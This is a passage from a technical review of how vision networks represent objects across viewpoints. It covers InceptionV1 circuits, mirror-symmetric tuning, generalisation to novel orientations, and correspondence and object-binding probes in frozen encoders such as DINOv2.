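*Zoom In* left intervention tests for later work. The slides report one such test, in which removing the detector for a right-facing head with a neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. The network therefore used this view-specific unit, and the direct routes did not fully make up for its loss. Olah gives no error rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

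### What the union unit discards

In the simplified circuit, the union unit had the value 0.6 for both a left-facing head and its mirror image. A later unit that received only this value could not recover the direction the head faced. Other units may still carry that information, so the network as a whole has not necessarily lost it.

The union unit does connect views through a shared output. Minsky's shared terminal did too, but it stood for one physical face of one cube, whereas the union unit stands for dogs' heads in general. Suppose a dog has a black patch over its right eye, and a photograph of its head facing left shows only its left eye. The union unit responds to that photograph, to a photograph of the same dog facing right, and to photographs of other dogs facing either way. Its response doesn't indicate which photographs show the same dog, and it need not carry any information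 about the patch.

The circuit also has no step in which the left profile activates a description of the right one. The connections between the pathways are negative, so a left-facing head makes the right-facing units respond less. This suits units that detect what is visible, since the image contains no right-facing head there. Another part of the network could still describe the hidden side, but the circuit works without such a description. Of the five claims about object views, the circuit supports view tolerance and a coarse viewpoint code.

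### Why mirror-image views produce similar responses

A dog's head is nearly symmetric, so its right profile looks much like its left profile flipped. A network that responds the same way to both might represent a solid, symmetric head, or it might just ignore the difference between an image and its mirror image. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) give strong evidence that the second, simpler explanation can be enough. They wanted to explain why some neurons in a face-processing area of the macaque brain respond similarly to left and right profiles but differently to a frontal view.

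They rendered 225 objects in nine categories, each from nine angles between left profile and right profile. For each layer of a network, they measured the difference *D*(*j*, *k*) between the activations for views *j* and *k*, defined as one minus their correlation. Their index of mirror-symmetric tuning is the correlation between *D*(*j*, *k*) and *D*(*j*, 10 − *k*) across pairs of views, excluding the frontal view. For example, view 7 is the mirror image of view 3, so the index compares the difference between views 1 and 3 with the difference between views 1 and 7. A high value means the layer distinguishes views but not mirror images. If a layer responds almost identically to every view, only noise remains in *D* and the index is close to zero.

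In AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional classifier, the results followed the symmetry of the objects. Its fully connected layers come after the convolutional layers, and each unit in them receives input from every position in the image.

| Objects | Symmetry | Index in convolutional layers | Index in fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools, animals | Left and right halves match | Below 0.1, sometimes negative | Above 0.6 |
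| Cars, boats | Front and back roughly match too | High from the first layer | High |
| Fruits, flowers | Radial, with no clear plane | Low | Low |

An untrained AlexNet showed no such jump. The index also peaked at the fully connected or average-pooling layers in VGG16, ResNet50, ConvNeXt, two networks for faces (VGGFace and EIG), and HMAX, a shallow model based on biology. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet did not show the effect.

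Farzmahdi and colleagues explain the jump in two steps. First, training makes the later convolutional layers approximately *reflection-equivariant*, meaning that flipping the image flips their maps. If *f* turns an image *x* into maps and *g* is a left-right flip, then *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*)). Second, the next layer pools each map across positions, for example by averaging it. An average does not depend on the order of the values, so the flip no longer changes the output.

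Consider an invented layer with one map for snouts and one for ears, each with three positions from left to right:

| View | Snout map | Ear map | Average snout response | Average ear response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left profile | 6, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Right profile | 0, 0, 6 | 3, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Front | 0, 3, 0 | 3, 0, 3 | 1 | 2 |

The maps differ for all three views before pooling. Pooling makes the outputs for the two profiles identical, but the output for the front view still differs from them. The macaque neurons show the same pattern, and producing it requires no information about the side of the head that faces away from the camera.

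The example assumes a snout map that responds to snouts pointing either way. A unit that responded only to left-pointing snouts would average 2 for the left profile and 0 for the right. InceptionV1 has many units like this in its middle layers, and *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* reports that mirrored pairs are common there. Flipping the image swaps the responses of the two units in a pair, so a later unit that responds equally to both profiles has to add the two responses, as happens in the dog-head circuit, as well as pool across positions.

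Several measurements in AlexNet fit the explanation. Equivariance to left-right flips increased through the convolutional layers and exceeded equivariance to upside-down flips or quarter turns. Replacing the first fully connected layer with a plain average of each map barely changed the mirror-symmetric tuning. The researchers also kept only the quarter of the pixels that most affected selected units and moved those fragments to random places. Most of the tuning survived, so it did not depend on the arrangement of a whole object.

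Training affects mirror-symmetric tuning by determining whether the network has to treat mirror images alike. Farzmahdi and colleagues trained four small networks of the same design. One learned to classify ten kinds of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10 images and developed considerable mirror-symmetric tuning for faces, even though CIFAR-10 has no category for human faces. Another learned to read digits from photographs of house numbers and developed very little. For the other two networks, the researchers flipped half of the digit images. When a flipped 7 still counted as a 7, tuning for faces rose to about the level of the CIFAR-10 network. When flipped digits counted as ten new categories, tuning stayed low. These last two networks were trained on the same images, so the difference came from the labels.

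The digit result matters most for the question of unseen sides because it shows that similar responses to opposite sides of an object are not evidence that a network has represented both sides together. A printed 7 is flat, so a network can learn to treat it and its mirror image as the same digit without learning anything about solid objects. Learning this was enough to make the network's responses to the left and right profiles of a face similar.

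Some mirror-symmetric units occur without training, in networks with random weights. Under a strict criterion, Farzmahdi and colleagues found more than twice as many in the first fully connected layer of a trained network as in that of a random-weight network. They also note that their simulations show one way to achieve view tolerance, and that other networks may achieve it differently.

Both sets of findings are now partly dated, because AlexNet and InceptionV1 are over a decade old and most of the image encoders in current research on object views are vision transformers. The one transformer that Farzmahdi and colleagues tested did not show the effect, so there is little reason to assume that DINOv2, for example, handles mirror images the same way. The evidence for the dog-head circuit comes from a single network. Olah and colleagues had found simpler features, such as curve detectors,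 in several convolutional networks, but called even that evidence anecdotal.

### Looking for view-specific features with sparse autoencoders

Single units are often hard to interpret. In InceptionV1, for example, unit 55 of mixed4e responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues also found that the layer after mixed4c spreads the information from a car detector in mixed4c over several units that mainly respond to dogs. They call this *superposition*, and suggest that it lets a network represent more features than it has units. A detector for one view of an object could likewise be spread over many units, and a researcher who examined the units one at a time would miss it.

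A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate such mixtures. It rewrites a list of activations **x** as a much longer list **z**, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then reconstructs **x** from **z**. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, used the form

**z** = TopK(*W*enc(**x** − **b**dec) + **b**enc), **x**′ = *W*dec **z** + **b**dec,

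where TopK keeps the 32 largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The list **z** has 16 times as many entries as **x**. Training reduces the squared difference between **x** and **x**′, and each entry of **z** becomes a candidate feature with its own direction in activation space.

Gorton (2024) had earlier applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. InceptionV1 has a family of units that detect curves at different orientations, but some orientations seem to have no unit. The autoencoders found features that filled gaps in this family. The network can therefore have a detector for an orientation even when no single unit detects it, and the same could be true of an object view.

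Bozoukov then studied the layers that contain most of the dog-head circuit. In mixed4b he found features for animals facing left and for animals facing right, and traced both to one feature in mixed4c. This resembles the union that Olah and colleagues had found among single units, but his tracing was indirect. He removed the whole activation vector at the image position most closely related to a feature, found the vector in the next layer that changed most, and matched it to the most similar feature there. Other information at the same position could have caused the change. The identity of the shared feature is also uncertain, because he describes it in one place as a detector for animals' faces and in another as a detector for animals near the bottom of the image. Similarly, some of his orientation features may respond to an animal's position in the image instead of the direction it faces.

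Searches found no study of current vision transformers that uses sparse autoencoders to identify features for particular views of an object and trace how later layers combine them. Rendered objects would make such a study fairly simple to start, since an experimenter could rotate one object in small steps and record which features respond at each angle.

Finding a feature for an unseen side would be harder, because researchers usually name a feature by what the images that activate it most have in common. In the hypothetical mug test, a feature for "red back" would respond to front views with a spiral, a row of dots and many other unrelated patterns. Someone looking only at these images would probably conclude that the feature had no single meaning. The experimenter would have to compare the feature's responses with the known colours of the backs, on mugs that were not used to choose the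 feature.

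## Recognising objects in orientations never seen in training

When a network recognises a mug from an odd angle, its training images may have included mugs at that angle. This is hard to rule out for a network trained on millions of photographs. Several research groups have therefore trained networks on objects whose views they controlled, so they knew which test views were new.

### Objects shown from every side and objects shown from few

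Cooper, Boix and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, trained networks to tell 50 individual objects apart, such as 50 aeroplanes. Depending on the run, the training images showed between 10 and 40 of the planes in every orientation and the rest in only a limited set, for example with the nose pointing down. The test showed the remaining planes in the orientations missing from their training images. The total number of training images stayed the same, so adding planes shown in every orientation increased the variety of the images but not their number.

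The main network was ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. It reached 100% accuracy on orientations covered in training. Its average accuracy on the missing orientations was far lower, although it rose with the number of planes shown in every orientation during training. In some of the missing orientations, accuracy was always well above the 2% expected from guessing among 50 planes, while in the rest it was at or below 2%.

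Scores probably fall below chance because only the fully seen planes appeared in the difficult orientations during training, so the network could learn to answer with one of their names for any image in those orientations. A very low score therefore doesn't prove that the activations contain no information about which plane is in the picture.

### Which rotations transfer

Cooper and colleagues built a simple formula that predicts accuracy in each orientation from the orientations in training. It has three components:

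- small rotations away from a training view, in any direction;
- *in-plane rotations*, which turn the whole picture like the hand of a clock;
- rotations that leave the object's silhouette the same.

With 40 fully seen objects, the correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was above 0.8 in every setting. With few fully seen objects, the network often failed to recognise objects in new orientations unless these were close to the training views. In-plane rotations became more important as the researchers added fully seen objects.

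An in-plane rotation reveals no new surface, so recognising the rotated object requires no knowledge of an unseen side. Matching silhouettes can be more misleading. An aeroplane has the same outline from directly above and directly below, so a network could recognise its unseen underside from the outline alone. Recognition generally did not transfer to larger rotations that changed the outline and brought new surfaces into view.

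Fully seen objects helped even when the partially seen objects were of a very different kind. Fully seen aeroplanes helped the network recognise partially seen Shepard–Metzler figures, the block shapes used in mental-rotation experiments, and vice versa. Three other convolutional networks showed the same general pattern. Adding random in-plane rotations to all the training images gave the highest accuracy on new orientations, but it was still far below the accuracy on familiar ones.

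### Units that respond across orientations

To explain the transfer, Cooper and colleagues examined the units in the layer just before the output. They gave each unit an invariance score between 0 and 1. The score is high if the unit responds to an object in both the training orientations and a set of new ones, and low if it responds in only one of the two sets. Scores were higher for the orientations to which recognition transferred, and accuracy on partially seen objects rose with the scores. A vision transformer showed the same trend, with higher scores overall. For most orientations, the average scores for fully seen and partially seen objects differed by no more than about 0.1.

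They attribute this to features that objects share. Suppose a unit detects a certain shape of tail fin. The fully seen planes show that fin from many angles, so the unit learns to respond to it at all of them. If a partially seen plane has a similar fin, the unit also responds to that plane at angles missing from its training images. Cooper and colleagues call this the *dissemination* of invariance from familiar objects to less familiar ones.

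The evidence is correlational, because no units were removed to see whether accuracy fell. Invariant units are also not the only way to recognise an object from several sides, since the network identified fully seen planes almost perfectly even in orientations with low invariance scores. It presumably used different units for different views and connected them to the same name at the output, much like the two pathways of the dog-head circuit. This can't work for a partially seen plane in an orientation missing from its training images, because no example connects the units for that view to the plane's name.

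### New combinations of car model and viewpoint

In *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained networks to identify both an object's category and its viewpoint. One of their datasets contains realistic renderings of five car models. They divided the views from front to side into five ranges of 18 degrees, giving 25 combinations of model and viewpoint. They held out five combinations from training, so that each model lacked one viewpoint and each viewpoint lacked one model. For example, a network might be trained on a Ford Thunderbird from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer from the side, then tested on the Thunderbird from the side.

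The researchers varied how many of the other 20 combinations appeared in training, but kept the number of training images at 3,400. With more combinations, accuracy on the held-out ones rose substantially, while accuracy on new images of the trained combinations fell somewhat. To check whether the gain came simply from adding views closer in angle to the held-out ones, the researchers started with the closest views and then added more distant ones. Accuracy on the held-out combinations still rose.

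They also compared a *shared* network, which uses the same convolutional layers for both tasks, with two *separate* networks, one for category and one for viewpoint. The shared network did as well or slightly better on trained combinations of category and viewpoint, but the separate networks did much better on held-out ones, even with one-eighth as many units as an enlarged shared network.

Madan and colleagues linked these results to two properties of single units. They averaged a unit's responses for each combination of category and viewpoint, and scaled the averages to lie between 0 and 1. Let *â* be the unit's mean response to the category it prefers, and *ā* its mean response to all the others. Its selectivity for category is then

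*S* = (*â* − *ā*) / (*â* + *ā*).

Its invariance to viewpoint is

*I* = 1 − (highest response − lowest response),

where both responses are to the preferred category. The *specialisation score* combines them as √(*S* × *I*). Suppose a unit's responses to the Thunderbird range from 0.8 to 1.0 across the five viewpoints and average 0.9, while its average response to other cars is 0.1. Then *S* and *I* are both 0.8, and so is the specialisation score. A unit that responds only to the Thunderbird from the front has perfect selectivity, but its invariance and specialisation scores are both 0. Viewpoint units have matching scores, with category and viewpoint exchanged.

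Specialisation rose as the training data became more varied, and it was higher in the separate networks. This fits the accuracy results, but again it is only a correlation. It also shows that a network needs little to pass such a test, since a perfectly specialised Thunderbird unit discards the viewpoint, just as the union unit for dogs' heads does. Using separate networks for identity and viewpoint worked best for new combinations, and it makes either network less likely to record how a particular car looks from a particular side.

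The networks also had to recognise the car models at angles from side to back, although their training views went no further than the side. More varied training data and separate networks helped here too. But a car's roofline and proportions are visible from many directions, so the networks could have identified a car from behind without representing its back.

### Three theories tested on paperclips

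Siddiqui and colleagues tested the stored-view, linear-combination and full-3D theories on wire shapes like bent paperclips. Almost all of a thin wire shape is visible from every angle, which removes one common reason why new views are difficult. The researchers trained ResNet-18 to tell up to 10,000 paperclips apart, always using rotations about the vertical axis.

| Theory | Prediction for the paperclips | Result |
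|---|---|---|
| Nearest stored view | Each training view helps only with angles close to it | Correct for one or two training views; with three or more, accuracy between them was much higher than predicted |
| Linear combination | A few views are enough for every angle about the vertical axis | Up to 21 views between −30° and 30° did not help much outside that range |
| Full 3D model | A few views are enough for rotations about any axis | Even with 12 views spaced evenly about the vertical axis, the network did poorly on the other axes |

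A smaller experiment shows the failure of nearest-view matching especially clearly. The researchers trained a network on views at −15° and 15°, then tested it at 0° and 30°. Both test angles are 15° from the nearest training view, so nearest-view matching would give equal accuracy. The network was more accurate at 0°, which lies between the two training views.

Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that linear combination comes closest to what the networks did, although none of the theories fits. Ullman and Basri's version assumes that the matching points across views are already known. The paperclip images do not give these matches, so the networks may have failed to find them even though combining the matched points would have worked. The results were broadly similar for untextured chairs, other backgrounds and VGG-11, another convolutional network. A vision transformer gave similar results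 with fewer objects but did not train successfully on 1,000.

The paperclip networks failed on in-plane rotations, whereas those of Cooper and colleagues often succeeded, probably because their training differed. Cooper's networks saw some objects in every orientation and could learn from them how in-plane rotation changes an image, but the paperclip networks saw no in-plane rotations in training. When Siddiqui and colleagues added such rotations to the training images, accuracy improved for that axis but not for the remaining one. The networks had become tolerant of in-plane rotation without forming a general 3D model.

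Networks trained on paperclips viewed at −60°, 0° and 60° also became much more accurate between 100° and 260° as the number of training paperclips increased from 10 to 10,000. Because that range contains no training views, Siddiqui and colleagues take this as a hint that the network shares knowledge between objects.

However, the training procedure also flipped images left to right at random. In the geometry that Ullman and Basri used, turning an object 180° about a vertical axis reverses the sign of each point's horizontal position, so a flipped front view of a thin wire is nearly the same as its view from behind. Flipping the three training views therefore approximates the views at 120°, 180° and 240°, all within the range that improved. The flips were used with 10 paperclips as well as with 10,000, so they do not explain why more objects helped, but they make the result weaker evidence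 that the network inferred what the paperclips looked like from behind.

### Transfer without a stored unseen side

The transfer that Cooper and colleagues found is a form of reuse, since what a network learns from planes seen in many orientations changes how it processes planes seen in only a few. A multi-view object representation requires a stricter form of reuse, between views of the same plane. Shared feature detectors are enough for the transfer between planes.

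If the partially seen planes had randomly coloured undersides, like the backs in the mug test, a network that had seen them only from above in training could still identify some of them from below by their outlines, without storing any information about the colours.

The failures are also hard to interpret. Cooper and colleagues speculate that new orientations are difficult because parts of an object hide other parts. Even a system that represents solid shape well could then be unable to connect some of their test views with the training views. But hidden parts cannot be the whole explanation, because the paperclips caused similar failures even though they hide little of themselves.

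The fully seen planes would be better candidates for a multi-view representation, because the training images showed all their sides. A network could have stored the colour of a plane's underside and activated that information when shown the plane from above. Cooper and colleagues measured how well the network identified these planes and how consistently its units responded to them, but neither measurement would reveal whether it had stored and activated such information.

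### Unusual poses in larger models

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested networks and people on 51 everyday objects, upright and rotated. They chose between two names for each image, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the networks and people.

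| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |

The researchers chose nearly half of the rotated images because another classifier, EfficientNet, had got them wrong, which makes the comparison with people harder on the networks. The five classifiers averaged 54.2% on those images and 80.0% on the ones EfficientNet got right. Even 80.0% is well below the accuracy of people with unlimited time.

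Gemini's result shows that a large model can come close to human accuracy on this test, but not how. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that models taking both images and text might compare the image with each suggested name, as people can. They also suggest that Gemini's training data may have been different. It could have included similar objects seen from similar angles, a possibility that controlled training excludes.

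All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and a limited search found no repeat of the test on models from 2026. A newer benchmark, *PoseBench* (2026), compares an image's frozen features with those of stored views and checks whether the closest matches show the object in the same pose. The objects range from household items to industrial parts without surface texture. This differs from testing recognition, because a network that responded identically to a mug from every side could name it correctly in any orientation and still fail to match its pose.

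## Matching points and grouping patches in frozen image encoders

A recognition test gives one answer per image. A vision transformer also produces a token for every patch, and comparing these tokens gives a finer test of whether a network connects different views of an object. Two patches from different images *correspond* if they show the same physical point, such as one corner of a mug's logo. They belong to the *same object* if they show any two parts of it, such as the logo and the handle. Researchers have tested correspondence between images, and the same-object relation within one image.

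### Depth and surface direction

Before testing correspondence, El Banani and colleagues checked what frozen features encode about the surface visible in one image. Their set of tests, Probe3D, includes probes for depth and for *surface normals*, the directions the surface faces at each pixel. Both probes are non-linear decoders that combine features from several layers, because the researchers saw no reason to expect a network to encode 3D properties linearly or in a single layer. They used photographs of rooms from the NYUv2 dataset and of individual objects from NAVI, which has an accurate 3D model aligned to each image.

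The table shows the percentage of pixels for which the predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true value, and the percentage for which the predicted surface direction was within 30 degrees of the true direction.

| Network | Depth, rooms | Depth, objects | Surface direction, objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 93.4 | 68.8 | 81.9 |
| Stable Diffusion | 82.6 | 51.9 | 77.6 |
| MAE | 67.9 | 36.3 | 70.0 |
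| CLIP | 52.1 | 25.0 | 56.1 |

The two depth columns are not comparable because the researchers rescaled each object's depth to run from 0 at its nearest point to 1 at its farthest. The networks rank in the same order in all three columns. The probe recovered details as fine as a cow's ear from DINOv2's features but produced blurred maps from CLIP's. For rooms, a probe can partly succeed by using rules such as "the floor is close and faces up". Such rules help less with objects, which appear in many poses, and CLIP's predictions for objects were clearly wrong.

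These networks differ in training data and architecture as well as training method. DINOv2's developers used NYUv2, among other datasets, to select its training images, which may improve its score on rooms. CLIP's weakness depends partly on its architecture. A version built on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, scored 78.1% for depth in rooms, while a vision transformer trained on the same captioned images scored 52.5%.

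### Finding the same point in another photograph

The correspondence test has no trained probe. For each point *p* in the first image, it finds the point in the second image whose features are most similar, using cosine distance *D*, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. Many of these matches are wrong, so the method ranks them by how clearly the best candidate *q*₀ beats the second-best, *q*₁:

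*r* = 1 − *D*(*p*, *q*₀) / *D*(*p*, *q*₁).

If the best match for a corner of the logo is at distance 0.1 and the next best is at 0.4, *r* is 0.75. A point on plain glaze might have candidates at 0.1 and 0.11, so *r* is 0.09. The method keeps the 1,000 matches with the highest *r*.

For rooms, El Banani and colleagues scored the matches by *reprojection error*. They used the known depth and camera positions to calculate where *p* should appear in the second image, then measured the distance in pixels from there to the matched point. This works badly for objects, because a point on the hidden side of a mug still has a calculated position in the image, where it overlaps the part of the mug in front of it. For objects, they therefore located both points on the 3D model and measured the distance between them.

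The table shows the percentage of matches on NAVI objects that fell within the allowed distance, grouped by the angle between the two views. The researchers tested four layers of each network, and the figures are for the layer with the highest average. DeiT III is a vision transformer trained as a supervised classifier.

| Network | 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.6 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 32.0 |
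| DeiT III | 91.5 | 62.8 | 34.3 | 22.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | 91.2 | 58.9 | 25.7 | 11.1 |
| MAE | 76.9 | 43.1 | 20.3 | 11.1 |
| CLIP | 42.3 | 26.2 | 16.2 | 10.7 |

Accuracy also fell steeply in images of rooms as the angle between views grew. Stable Diffusion's accuracy dropped from 66.4% for angles of less than 15 degrees to 8.4% for angles of more than 60 degrees.

Some of the decline on objects would occur even with perfect features, because two views share less surface as the angle between them grows. For an upright cylinder seen from far away, the fraction of its first image that is still visible after a turn of θ is (1 + cos θ)/2, which is 98% at 15 degrees and 37% at 105. The remaining points have no correct match, and the ranking may not remove all of them. The loss of shared surface can't explain the differences between networks, because all of them received the same pairs. Stable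 Diffusion and DINOv2 are about equally accurate for small turns, but DINOv2 is almost three times as accurate for the largest ones.

In another example, the matches for a toy eagle fail after an in-plane rotation, so features can be inconsistent even when both images show the same side of an object.

### Two explanations for the failures

El Banani and colleagues conclude that the features describe the visible surface but are not consistent across views. They suggest two explanations. The networks may learn a separate representation for each view, perhaps connected as in Koenderink and van Doorn's aspect graph. Or they may just be good "image models", whose features distinguish the contents of a picture well enough to support estimates of depth and surface direction without representing the object as a solid.

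Both explanations predict poor matching across large changes in viewing angle. But the arcs of an aspect graph link neighboring views, so under the first explanation the network should also connect its description of a mug's front to its description of the side. Probe3D doesn't test for such connections. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, and these results don't contradict it.

In *semantic correspondence*, the task is to match parts with the same name on different objects of one kind, such as the front left legs of two chairs. Stable Diffusion did this well for chairs seen from similar angles. When the angles differed, it still matched legs to legs but often chose the wrong leg. El Banani and colleagues think its features combine the kind of part with its position in the picture, as in "chair leg on the right". Turning the chair can change which leg fits that description. Similarly,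 when the view of an aeroplane changed a lot, Stable Diffusion confused the left and right tail stabilisers but still found the vertical one.

Later layers seem to rely more on the kind of part a patch shows. From the third of DINOv2's four tested layers to the last, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 90.6% on small turns but rose from 20.5% to 32.0% on the largest turns. Information that a patch shows a beak helps to find the beak from a very different angle, even if it makes the exact point less certain.

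### Labelling objects at new camera angles

Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, tested a looser kind of match on newer networks. They took images of 15 kinds of object, including sofas, toy cows and broccoli, from the MVImgNet dataset and sorted them by how far the camera had moved from its first position, in steps of 15 degrees up to 90. For images from some of these angles, they stored each patch's features in a memory, along with the class the patch shows. To label a patch in an image from another angle, their method, which requires no training, finds the 30 most similar patches in the memory and combines their labels.

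The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes and the background. The memory held four angles between 0 and 90 degrees in the easiest condition and only the first of these in the hardest.

| Network | Four angles in memory | One angle in memory |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 |
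| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 |

DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2, and TIPS learns from images and text. DINOv3's score fell by less than 0.04 when the memory shrank to one angle, so its patches remained recognisable as parts of a sofa or a toy cow across a wide range of views.

CLIP's results show how much this test differs from matching points. In the hardest condition, CLIP scored only 0.027 below DINOv2. But in Probe3D, even for turns of under 30 degrees, CLIP found the right point in 42.3% of cases and DINOv2 in 90.6%. A patch from a toy cow's flank can get the right label by matching any part of any toy cow in the memory. The test therefore measures whether class information is stable across views, not whether the network connects two views of one particular cow.

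With one angle in memory, every network's score fell most at the first small turns and then levelled off. Lilova and colleagues take this as evidence of sensitivity to small changes of viewpoint. But they measured each drop relative to the score at 0 degrees, where the memory contains the same views that are being labelled, so some of the initial drop may just reflect the loss of near-perfect matches.

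### Views where small camera movements matter

Averages over wide ranges of angle can hide abrupt changes at particular views. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, looked for such changes in nine networks, using one feature vector *f*(*v*) for the whole image from viewpoint *v*. Their instability score is the average cosine distance between that vector and those for the neighbouring viewpoints *N*(*v*):

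instability(*v*) = (1/|*N*(*v*)|) Σ *D*(*f*(*v*), *f*(*u*)), summed over all *u* in *N*(*v*).

One of the researchers' datasets has 8,200 household objects, each rendered every 5 degrees around a full circle. They labelled the views with about the top 3% of scores unstable and sorted them into two groups. *Accidental* views hide an object's structure, as when a painting seen exactly edge-on looks like a line. The others were probably rare in the networks' training data, such as a mattress seen from the front, which can look like a closed laptop.

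CLIP was much worse at naming objects from unstable views. Its top five choices included the correct category for 68.7% of stable views, 42.6% of rare views and 3.0% of accidental views. Networks also tended to agree on which views were accidental. On average, two networks agreed on 52% of the views that at least one of them classed as accidental, but on only 12% of those that at least one classed as rare. This suggests that the rare views depend more on each network's training.

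Accidental views are close to what Koenderink and van Doorn called visual events, since a slight movement of the camera brings the whole face of the painting into view. A network with a separate description for each view should change its activations abruptly there, but a network that simply describes the image should too, because the image changes abruptly. Instability at these views is not always a fault. An edge-on view shows almost nothing of the painting's face, so a network that has never seen the painting cannot keep its features constant by filling in what is there.

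### Depth probes and video models

A network could fail the correspondence test and still contain the information needed to relate two views, because nearest-neighbour matching requires a point's features to stay similar across views. In principle, those features could differ in every view and still encode the point's position in a shared coordinate system, and a trained probe could read out that position.

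Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, trained such a probe on networks that learn from video. The probe takes the frozen features of four frames and predicts the depth at each pixel, the camera's position for each frame, and a *point map*, which gives the 3D position of every visible point in the coordinates of the first frame. Predicting a point map requires relating the frames to one another, whereas depth can be estimated for each frame separately.

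The probe's attention layers exchange information between frames, so it could do some of this work itself. To find out how much, the researchers also trained it on DINOv2 features extracted from each frame separately. They also compared the results with Fast3R, a network trained specifically to predict 3D points from several images. V-JEPA learns from video without labels, while CogVideoX and WAN2.1-14B generate video. Lower errors are better, and only figures in the same column are comparable.

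| Features | Depth error, objects | Point error, objects | Depth error, scenes | Point error, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.209 | 0.559 | 0.534 | 2.814 |
| V-JEPA | 0.214 | 0.439 | 0.613 | 1.576 |
| CogVideoX | 0.231 | 0.485 | 0.608 | 1.748 |
| WAN2.1-14B | 0.151 | 0.284 | 0.323 | 1.051 |
| Fast3R | 0.145 | 0.262 | 0.514 | 1.379 |

DINOv2 scores slightly better than V-JEPA and CogVideoX on depth, but its point errors are much higher, especially for large scenes. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that depth is not necessarily the best measure of 3D awareness across different families of networks, and they say the same of consistency between views. WAN2.1-14B was not trained on 3D data, but it beat Fast3R on scenes, which were outside Fast3R's training data.

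This suggests that some video models relate frames to one another before the probe is applied. The comparison isn't controlled, since the networks also differ in size and training data. Larger models didn't always do better. The larger version of WAN had a 23% lower point error than the smaller one, but the larger CogVideoX did slightly worse than its smaller version. The correct answers came from running VGGT, another network that reconstructs scenes, on every frame of each video, so the errors measure disagreement with VGGT's reconstruction. A point map also contains only points that are visible in some frame, so a low error doesn't show that the features for the front of a mug contain anything about its back.

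### Testing whether two patches belong to one object

Correspondence applies only to surface visible in both images. The same-object relation is broader because it also links parts that look nothing alike, such as a mug's logo and handle. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe could detect this relation from pairs of patch tokens.

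A linear probe on the two tokens is badly suited to telling whether two patches belong to the same object. Suppose one number in each token is +1 for patches of mug A and −1 for patches of mug B. The two numbers add up to 2 for a pair from A, −2 for a pair from B, and 0 for a mixed pair. No single threshold on the sum separates 2 and −2 from 0. Multiplying the numbers works, because the product is 1 for both matching pairs and −1 for the mixed one.

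Li and colleagues therefore used a *quadratic probe*. For tokens **x** and **y**, it computes

p(same object) = σ(**x**ᵀ*W***y** + *b*),

where σ turns a score into a probability, as in the linear probe for the mugs' backs. The term **x**ᵀ*W***y** is a weighted sum of products, each multiplying one number from **x** by one number from **y**. Training adjusts the weights in *W*, which is symmetric so that the order of the patches makes no difference. Attention also compares tokens by multiplying their entries, so a later layer could in principle use information in this form.

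They trained and tested the probe on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes with an outline for each object. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 0.78 |
| Supervised classifier | 84.2 | 0.39 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 0.65 |
| MAE | 76.3 | 0.13 |

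The probe on DINOv2 made about 64% fewer errors than always giving the same answer, while the probe on MAE made about 14% fewer. On DINOv2, the quadratic probe also beat a probe that first assigned each patch to a class and then compared the classes, so the tokens contain information that distinguishes objects of the same class.

Li and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a similar red car of another make and a red boat to see where this information arises. In DINOv2's early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers it separated the individual cars, and towards the final layers it increasingly treated all the cars as one object.

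Li and colleagues prove that a transformer layer can treat two identical patches differently only if their position codes differ. DINOv2 must therefore have separated the identical cars by their positions in the image. That separation may not help match views of the same car, because in a second photograph the car may appear elsewhere and the other car may appear in its former position.

### Does the network use the grouping?

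Li and colleagues tested whether the same-object information matters by using the trained probe to isolate part of each token at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, then shuffling that part among the patches of an image. When they trained new linear layers on the altered tokens, the score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the score for labelling classes fell from 44.1% to 39.2%. The shuffling also raised DINOv2's training error from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead used the true outlines to average this part over each object's patches, the score for individual objects rose from 35.1% to 37.0%.

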